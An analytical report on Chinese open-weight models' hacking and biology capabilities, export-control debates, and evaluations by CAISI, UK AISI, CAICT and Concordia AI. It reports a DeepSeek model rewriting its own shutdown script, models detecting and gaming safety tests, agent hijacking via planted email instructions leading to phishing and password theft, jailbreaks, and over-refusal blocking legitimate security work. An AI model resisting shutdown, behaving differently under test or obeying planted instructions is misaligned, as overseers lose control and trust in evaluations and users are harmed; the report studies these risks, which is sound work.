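Anthropic's restrictions began before the public had access, whereas Zhipu was already selling GLM-5.3 to subscribers while its partners were still evaluating the model. In August, when Zhipu's limits were about to expire, OpenAI and Anthropic still required organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. MiniMax's approach is the most similar to Anthropic's, since both companies offer a weaker model to the public and a stronger one to a small, selected group.

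The American restrictions also have problems. Anthropic chose who got Mythos, and organisations elsewhere had to wait. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, for American and Chinese developers alike. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with strong cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", he linked to GLM-5.3, a cheaper competitor to his own company's products. His warning could still be correct, but his conflict of interest is a reason to judge it on the evidence.

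### Government talks and proposals

Since June 2026, Chinese officials have held private talks on limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce leads the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu have taken part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the strongest future models inside China. Cheung and Wang report that officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

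In October, the government proposed rules on approval for sharing frontier models abroad and on exports of AI technology for generating malware, but neither was yet in force.

The automatic approval planned for open-source technology would make little sense as a safety policy, because downloaded weights come without the developer's filters. It makes more sense as trade policy, because openly published models win users around the world, while competitors would most like to copy the methods behind closed models. The malware proposal is closer to a safety measure, although it also concerns exports and would not affect misuse within China.

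Chinese scholars have suggested rules that deal more directly with dangerous weights. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file with a regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to export controls.
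- Core technology that affects national security would generally stay closed, with only limited exceptions.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second test would have barred GLM-5.3, along with most good programming models, since the same skill helps people fix their software. A workable rule would need a threshold, such as a minimum improvement over the tools attackers already have. DeepSeek's release tiers use a similar comparison.

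In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the case for tiers to a national audience. Cheung and Wang took this as a sign of growing support, but as of mid-August they had found nothing about tiers in legislation.

### Why Beijing still allows open weights

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

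Chinese developers have several reasons to accept some risk in publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and publishing weights lets developers elsewhere help improve Chinese models. Chinese chip makers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. Government, financial and military users can run such a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut off their access.

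A senior engineer at Zhipu also argued to Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little because most people lack the computing power to run them at a threatening scale. But organised criminals can rent hardware, and by 2 September other developers had made compressed versions of GLM-5.3, one set of which had been downloaded 74,544 times. An earlier tool could run GLM-5.2 in about 25 gigabytes of memory, though slowly.

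Webster doubts that political dissent would lead to a ban, because the models have some censorship built in and the Chinese internet is closely monitored. A major cyberattack traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen, seems more likely to trigger one. Officials may also be relying on Chinese models' lag behind American ones to give them time to block a dangerous release. This would work only if American companies disclose what they find and the lag stays long enough for officials to act.

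Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 five weeks later, after taking part in the ministry's talks. Officials may have encouraged the delay, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

### Safety, trade and publicity

One way to separate the motives for a restriction is by whom it excludes. A safety measure should exclude people who might misuse a model, wherever they are, while an export control excludes foreigners, including those who would use the model to defend hospitals. Zhipu's two-week delay looks more like a safety measure than its licence condition does, because the delay applied to everyone and the condition affects only the largest hosting companies. MiniMax's limits serve both purposes, since they exclude both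 the general public and foreign researchers.

Competition also pushes companies to publish their weights. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in 2025 that the company had to do so to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". In June 2026 Zhipu promoted GLM-5.2's openness in the same week that an American ban made Anthropic's Fable unavailable. Withholding weights for long would weaken that selling point, so even a short delay would hurt Zhipu more than a company with closed models.

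Wagner saw the delay as evidence that Chinese management of open-weight risks was "becoming more sophisticated", according to ChinaTechNews. Concordia AI published a framework with Zhipu three months later, so Wagner was not entirely detached, but later events fit this view. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1's hacking skills in October, and MiniMax and DeepSeek announced their restrictions in December. The Global Times approved of the trend and quoted Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who described it as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" and said companies were not abandoning open source. Praise in a state newspaper makes it easier for other companies to hold back a model without seeming unpatriotic or behind.

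The more sceptical view is that these short delays advertise how powerful a model is. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie introduced GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", and the company published the model's hacking scores without saying what score would have led it to keep the weights private. The launch did not raise Zhipu's share price, which fell 3.6% that day.

The sceptical view fits GLM-5.3 better. The wait was no longer than Moonshot's, the published hacking scores did not change, and the restrictions on the weights ended almost completely on release. Still, Zhipu set a useful precedent by publicly accepting that a model's abilities can be a reason to wait. MiniMax's decision is stronger evidence of real control, because the company gave up something it could have sold to everyone. How much it gave up will become clearer when the M4 weights come out and outsiders can test whether the abilities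 are really missing.

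## Tests of Chinese models by foreign evaluators

The British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights. On 23 July 2026, they reported that K3 was well behind the strongest American models at carrying out cyberattacks, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting one. Evaluators outside China have published several such studies since 2025, which fill some of the gaps in the developers' own model cards. Most of these studies come from the United States, whose companies compete with the Chinese developers.

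### Kimi K3 and the simulated company network

The first of the two tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The lowest stages include making the program crash, and the highest is running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to taking over the target. K3 did better than Zhipu's GLM-5.2 but never reached the highest stage. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

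In the second test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try many times. If the rate were 10% and the attempts were independent, they would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one because it has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself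 once someone had given it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing exploits or attacking the network. At the time, Moonshot offered the model only as a hosted service, so the company could have added filters. The evaluators did not specify which filters were running, and they tested the American models with their filters switched off. The result therefore shows that K3 would help with an attack, but it does not show how much more readily K3 would help than the publicly available versions of the American models.

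The joint assessment does not give the lag in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, has the closest estimate and covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The gap was larger on the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

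Neither figure applies directly to K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on both of the joint tests. UK AISI also warned that its estimates do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The gap between K3 and the strongest American models in July suggests that open models had not yet matched that jump.

Open models are also much cheaper to use. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls, but the lower price means that defenders have less protection than the lag in ability suggests.

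### CAISI's evaluations since 2025

CAISI published four evaluations of Chinese models before or alongside the K3 evaluation. The most detailed is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table gives one cyber result from each evaluation, with the strongest American model in the comparison.

| Chinese model and test date | American comparison models | Cyber result | Main finding on misuse safeguards |
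|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cybench: V3.1 40%, GPT-5 74% | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak; American models 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Cybench: 40%, GPT-5 74% | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | CTF-Archive: 32%, GPT-5.5 71% | None reported |
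| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | CTF-Archive: 39%, GPT-5.5 71% | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 exploit-development tasks |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Strongest American cyber models | Simulated network: step 17, American models step 28.5 | Did not stop attempts at cyberattack |

Cybench and CTF-Archive are both collections of hacking puzzles, but they contain different puzzles, and the 285 in CTF-Archive are difficult. V4 Pro's score of 32% on CTF-Archive therefore does not mean that it was worse than V3.1.

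CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for V4 Pro by giving each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. A model's chance of solving a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the two scores are equal and rises as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI then converts the ability scores to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 would solve roughly 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance. V4 Pro's score was closest to GPT-5's. The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely by subject. V4 Pro scored within a few points of GPT-5.5 on the mathematics tests but less than half as high on the hacking puzzles.

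DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, six months less than CAISI's estimate. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some non-public ones, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions or report only flattering scores. The difference between the estimates is a good reason to want outside safety tests too, because developers have at least as much to gain from choosing their own questions when the tests measure safety.

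The safety results are too scattered to show a steady trend. In 2025 CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

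GLM-5.2 did much better the following July. CAISI found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones, against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model. This second test is a narrow basis for comparison because it used only one type of attack and one malicious task.

GLM-5.2 also complied with few of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. That is far below the 94% for R1-0528, though the two models come from different companies and were tested on different requests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The improvement therefore seems mostly limited to Zhipu.

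### What GLM-5.2 refused

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a starker result when it tested GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. (Dual-use biology is research that could help cure or cause disease.) GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

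The Next Web's account, which relies on TechCrunch's reporting, does not give the number of tasks or a refusal rate for GPT-5.5. A result of "none" would be stronger evidence from 500 tasks than from ten. It is also unclear whether SaferAI ran the downloaded weights or used Zhipu's own service, which may have had filters. Zhipu did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests seems to contradict SaferAI's, probably because the two evaluators used different kinds of test. Each of CAISI's 30 requests clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks with no stated criminal purpose, the model worked through all of them without refusing. SaferAI's benchmark probably resembled these tasks more than the requests. If so, GLM-5.2's training made it better at recognising criminal intentions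 than dangerous work, and a refusal rate based on openly malicious requests would make the model look safer than it is.

Training a model to do better at this is hard because a security team testing its own company's software needs the same exploit as a criminal. Opus 4.7's constant refusals would have frustrated that team too. Hugging Face's investigators had the same trouble with American models in July. A developer with a hosted service can at least verify its customers' identities and allow the security team's requests.

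CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. Both studies show that GLM-5.2's refusals are weak in biology, but neither shows that it could help someone make a weapon.

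Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A criminal may well get more from a slightly weaker model that always helps than from a stronger one that usually refuses. However, closed American models do not always refuse. The Next Web also reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch these jailbreaks.

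### The CNAS assessment of seven developers

In June 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), an assessment of models from Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. *Red Lines* concludes that the models are a serious and growing threat to American national security. It combines other people's tests with model cards, threat reports and accounts of how people use the models, so some of its claims are much better supported than others.

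| Claim | Basis | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agents are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | CAISI's 2025 hijacking test | A direct test, but of one older model |
| Chinese models can help with individual stages of a cyberattack | Cybench scores from several evaluators | Direct tests with differing set-ups |
| DeepSeek-R1 knows more practical virology than trained virologists | 38.6% on a written test, against a human average of 22.6% | A test of knowledge, not of laboratory work |
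| Some developers' newer models stopped refusing harmful biology questions | Refusals fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's | A direct test of refusals |
| Developers restored those refusals only to match published scores | Refusals recovered after the scores came out | Inference from timing |
| Chinese intelligence services can exploit flaws in the models before users learn of them | A 2021 rule on reporting software flaws to the government | Inference from the law |

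The collapse in refusals is the most useful of these findings for judging safety practice. It happened when the developers moved to reasoning models, which suggests they did not carry their safety training over to the new generation or check whether it still worked. Remler also claims that the developers later repaired the refusals to match public benchmarks. This is plausible but hard to establish, because a responsible company would also fix a fault after an outside test revealed it.

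Remler's claim that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risk goes beyond the evidence. In the same assessment, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refused harmful biology questions at high rates, and Moonshot had included biological weapons in its published red-teaming of Kimi K2. There is much better support for the narrower criticism that these companies had not published tests of whether their models could give real help with a biological weapon.

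CAISI's figures also do not support the claim that Chinese models become more aligned with Communist Party ideology "with each newer, better model". CAISI asked DeepSeek's models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In Chinese, the share of party talking points in the answers rose from 9.3% for the original R1 to 25.7% for the version released four months later. But in its next evaluation, CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored as the later R1 in Chinese, and less censored in English. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, released between those two models, scored only about 14% in Chinese. CAISI had expanded the question set by the later evaluation and warned that scores from the two evaluations were not directly comparable.

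Remler illustrates the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks with a largely automated campaign that a probably Chinese group ran using Anthropic's Claude. The campaign is evidence of what Chinese attackers want to do with AI, but not of what Chinese models could do for them. In the Cybench comparison, some of the American scores come from the developers' own model cards. Those developers gave their models better tools than the independent evaluators used, and better tools raise scores on the same tasks, so part of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the test set-up.

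Remler argues persuasively that governments should ask what Chinese models can do rather than how far behind they are. If a Chinese model can break into a hospital's weakly defended network, the hospital is hardly safer because an American model could have done it faster. By this standard, K3's one complete attack on the simulated network matters more than its average of 17 steps.

### Downloaded weights against guarded services

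CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the other open models on its own servers without adding external filters. It measured the American models' abilities using versions with the external filters switched off, and tested their safeguards using the public versions with the filters on.

Testing with the filters off fairly measures what the models can do, but it overstates how much hacking help an ordinary customer can get from an American model. The practical advantage of using an American model for an attack is therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 indicates that it could even disappear.

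The safeguard tests compare a Chinese model without filters to an American model with them. This is a reasonable way to assess what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets, but not a fair way to judge whether Zhipu trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does. CAISI acknowledged that tests of Zhipu's or DeepSeek's own hosted services might give different results. DeepSeek's own tests of R1 with and without filters showed that the difference can be large.

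An American open-weight model without filters would make a better comparison for refusal training. CAISI included OpenAI's gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but the headline figure of 8% combines all the American reference models. In the 2026 safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, all the American models were closed. Some of the gap that these studies attribute to Chinese developers may therefore be due to the difference between open and closed models.

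CAISI did not try altering GLM-5.2's weights to remove its refusals, which an attacker could do, and described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Testers with an interest in the result

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI and the state of international competition. When the centre published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to CAISI. The centre is also the government's main point of contact for the American AI industry, and it keeps that role under its new name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

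Remler, a former State Department adviser, has a more openly political aim. In an August article for Just Security, he urged the United States to take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers" and called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak". The month before, CAISI had described GLM-5.2's safeguards and security as "mixed". SaferAI has no such national stake, but Papadatos believes the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities as open weights, so SaferAI's findings also support a position it already held.

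These interests have affected the presentation more than the measurements. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4 Pro's lower cost than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, independently found GLM-5.2 about as skilled on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, the model CAISI had also matched it to. CAISI's choice of what to test is harder to defend. Its evaluation of V4 Pro covered ability and cost but not safeguards, and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking measured censorship but reported no test of whether the model would help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

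Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and CAISI and UK AISI together took one week to assess K3. The K3 assessment was early enough to warn defenders before the weights were released, but it covered only cyberattack. NIST has since published a notice on GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu delayed releasing in August for safety checks. A three-day deadline would probably produce more reports as narrow as the one on K3, since biological tests need specialists to judge the answers. Developers could ease this problem by giving outside evaluators access before launch and letting them publish what they find.

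## Tests of Chinese models by Chinese evaluators

In July 2025 the state think tank CAICT rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models as medium or high risk, but it published most of the results without naming the models. Companies take part in its tests voluntarily, and the tests are separate from the assessment the law requires before a public launch. Concordia AI, which also tests models in Beijing, compares developers by name.

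### CAICT's test of 15 coding models

CAICT tested 15 open-source models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI. The tests covered malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malicious software. The models had to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain what a piece of code does.

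The models did worst at the first task. *AI Safety in China* reports that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When evaluators used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of malicious requests to rewrite code.

These results are more informative than a refusal rate alone because CAICT checked whether the code worked. To measure how much the models help attackers, CAICT would also need to know how often the same non-experts succeed with only a search engine. The models are old, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is probably much better at this work than any GLM model CAICT tested.

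CAICT rated one model "controllable" (its mildest class), three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. The class names show only the order of the classes. Because the tests covered both malfunctions and misuse, a medium rating could describe a model that writes unreliable code or one that readily writes malware. The developers had already published all 15 models, so a high rating could not have stopped a release.

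### What missing names do to accountability

Only four models were in the two mildest classes, so at least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. The totals are much less informative about DeepSeek and Zhipu. Zhipu could have made all four of the safest models, or both of the high-risk ones, so the ratings wouldn't help a hospital choose between a DeepSeek model and a GLM model for its programmers.

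More companies may take part if the results are anonymous, and CAICT can still tell each developer privately what it found. But customers can't tell which models are high-risk, so they can't avoid them. Outsiders also can't check whether a developer fixed the problems in its next version, so the developer faces little public pressure to fix them quickly.

CAICT also reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content at triple the previous rate when evaluators tried to induce it. Without the model's name or the original rate, readers can't tell whether the rate rose, for example, from 1% to 3% or from 25% to 75%.

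CAICT sometimes names the models it tests. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI. CAICT called this a new type of content risk, presumably because users may be able to read reasoning that a filter on the final answer would miss. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly, which wastes computing power and could let an attacker overload a service.

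Naming a product also helps people fix its flaws. According to AI Safety in China, in early 2026 researchers from CAICT and two Chinese universities disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China, and provided a patch.

### AI Safety Benchmark 2.0

CAICT launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and originally tested harmful content, resistance to attack and the safety of applications. The results it published in 2025 were narrower, covering only hallucinations, or invented facts, and the security of coding models. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added three areas:

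- Frontier safety covers deception, loss of control, a model's awareness of itself, and misuse in dangerous fields.
- Scenario safety covers particular industries, such as energy, finance and transport.
- Emerging applications cover agents and the platforms that run them.

Only three months earlier, CAICT had given loss of control a "medium-low" priority in a 58-page report on AI safety. It ranked each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. Loss of control scored very high on severity but low on the other two. This method partly counts immaturity twice, since loss of control seems unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature. The report also left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

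The new benchmark broadens what CAICT intends to test, but the categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new areas. The first results of the year covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely wrote harmful text, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAISI found a similar gap in GLM-5.2 between refusing malicious requests and refusing harmful tasks. Developers appear to have trained their models more thoroughly to avoid harmful text than to refuse harmful tasks.

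For the main 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The tests Ding picked out include the security of coding models, AI on smartphones, and the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models. Another measures how much coding AI does autonomously, which could be relevant to loss of control. None of the tests Ding picked out is about deception or weapons.

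Certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part, but companies choose which models to register and can leave out the weak ones. If CAICT names the models that earn certificates and keeps the others anonymous, the public will hear mainly about successes.

### Severe-risk tests at research institutes

Chinese research institutes have published more on severe risks than CAICT has. Their work includes Shanghai AI Lab's tests for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 leading models and found widespread weaknesses, particularly around agents that act too independently, scientific uses and catastrophic risks.

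Shanghai AI Lab, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also built PACEbench, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks in more realistic conditions, as AI Safety in China described in late 2025. A model attacks several computers without knowing which are vulnerable, has to combine exploits, and faces working defences. The seven frontier models tested completed some simple tasks but did much worse on networks with several machines. None got past defences such as web application firewalls, which block suspicious traffic to a website.

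PACEbench includes the defences that were missing from the simulated network on which the British and American governments tested Kimi K3, and its results suggest that those defences matter a lot. But the seven models it tested are older than K3, so its conclusion that models at the time posed no significant threat in real attacks needs to be checked again with newer ones.

### How Concordia AI's risk index works

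Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to track models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

Concordia AI gives each model a capability score and a safety score. The capability tests measure potentially dangerous skills, such as exploiting software flaws or correcting errors in a laboratory procedure. The safety tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and answers honestly. Concordia AI then combines the two scores into a risk index.

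A simple formula, which is an illustration and not necessarily Concordia AI's own, shows how such an index behaves. Multiply the capability score by the shortfall in safety:

risk = capability × (100 − safety) / 100

Suppose a model scores 50 for capability and 70 for safety. Its risk is 50 × (1 − 0.70), or 15. The developer then releases a reasoning version with a capability score of 75 and the same safety score, and the risk rises to 22.5. The new model refuses as often as before, but its risk is 50% higher because its harmful answers are more useful. To bring the risk back to 15, the developer would have to raise the safety score to 80.

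Concordia AI's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Reasoning models also made up most of what Concordia AI calls the risk Pareto frontier, the set of models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

Any such index depends on how well the tests bring out a model's abilities. The best score on the Cybench hacking puzzles on Concordia AI's platform was 40, even though the platform included GPT-5, for which CAISI had reported 74% in September 2025. Concordia AI may have used weaker tools or a different selection of puzzles. Either way, its capability scores are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating the most an attacker could achieve.

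Concordia AI's safety scores are also less reliable for open-weight models. Open and closed models scored about the same on safety overall, but users can remove an open model's refusals, so an open model poses a greater risk than a closed model with the same score.

### Chinese and Western models compared

Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. This measure cannot fall, because it tracks only the riskiest model so far in each area. The typical model may have changed much less.

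| Model family | Country | Change in the risk index over the year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | United States | Low and stable in all four areas |
| Grok | United States | Sharp rise for loss of control |
| DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax | China | Early rise, then a fall, for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks |
| Hunyuan | China | Steep rise for biological risks |

Results varied within both the US and China. OpenAI and Anthropic did best, but xAI's Grok became riskier. Three Chinese families improved, while Tencent's Hunyuan became riskier. The Hunyuan result fits the collapse in refusals of harmful biology questions that CNAS later reported for Tencent's models, but CNAS relied on other people's tests, so its report may not be independent confirmation.

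Most models had weak safeguards, regardless of where they were developed. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful prompts in SOSBench-Bio, a set of biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. On the equivalent chemistry test, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts. Concordia AI also tried 31 jailbreak methods, and only GPT and Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

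These weaknesses matter more as models gain practical knowledge. Four models did better than human experts at correcting problems in biological procedures, and two did better at planning how to clone DNA. Both results come from written tests, which do not measure laboratory skill.

Concordia AI used honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty is a reasonable but incomplete sign, because a model could openly refuse an order to stop.

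By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the platform's report of 29 May, listed in AI Safety in China. This is because a developer can train a model on thousands of harmful requests and count how many it refuses, whereas it is much harder to train an agent to accept correction during a long task, or to tell whether the training has worked. Chinese rules and customers also put more pressure on companies to prevent harmful answers than to prevent an agent from resisting its operators.

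The improvement in misuse safeguards was uneven. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, tried a three-year-old jailbreak that tells a model to ignore its safety training. Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted it, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did not, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

On 12 August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible with May's, because a model's safeguards can improve while its abilities grow faster. But the rises in the first report were far smaller, at 17% to 50%. Part of the jump may come from changes to the tests or the scale, since Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July.

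The platform also covers developers from both countries, and American models had improved unusually sharply at cyberattacks in April. The August finding is therefore good evidence that frontier models generally became more dangerous in 2026, but weaker evidence about Chinese companies in particular.

### Models that recognise tests or resist shutdown

Safety tests are unreliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Neo Research placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for recognising the test, Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, so the problem is not specific to Chinese models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier.

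The Next Web says the scores count models that both recognised the test and changed their behaviour, while Chow defines the measure as recognition alone. The scores matter less under Chow's definition, because a model that notices a test may still behave as it normally would. Under either definition, a higher score gives more reason to doubt that a model's good behaviour will continue in real use. V4 Pro's low score is not very reassuring, since Neo Research attributed it to weaker reasoning, which DeepSeek will presumably improve.

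In Concordia AI's shutdown test of November 2026, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Even 12% is high for an agent that people stop often. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in ten shutdowns would be 72% with guardrails and over 99% without them. These figures count attempts, which may not have succeeded, and the model might have behaved better or worse than in real use if it recognised the test.

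### Ties to government and industry

CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for both developing and overseeing China's technology industry. CAICT also recruits companies for its tests with the help of the AIIA, the industry body behind the 2024 safety commitments. Most of the coding models did badly, so CAICT's findings do not look like an attempt to flatter the companies. The conflict of interest is more visible in its decision to withhold names, which lets it warn the industry about a problem without driving customers away from any one company.

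Another body under the ministry may become even closer to the companies it tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the body was recruiting companies in July to help build a new benchmark. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard for public chatbots, so it will probably repeat much of what companies already have to test. Its six main subjects include content safety, fairness and privacy, but not dangerous capabilities.

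The same people also help to write the standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice-chairs. Evaluators should have a say in the standards because they know from experience which tests work, but Shanghai AI Lab trains its own models as well as testing other developers', so it has an interest in standards that its models can meet. Zhou has suggested that countries explore recognising one another's test results, according to AI Safety in China. Foreign regulators would be unlikely to accept CAICT's results if it does not disclose which model it tested or how.

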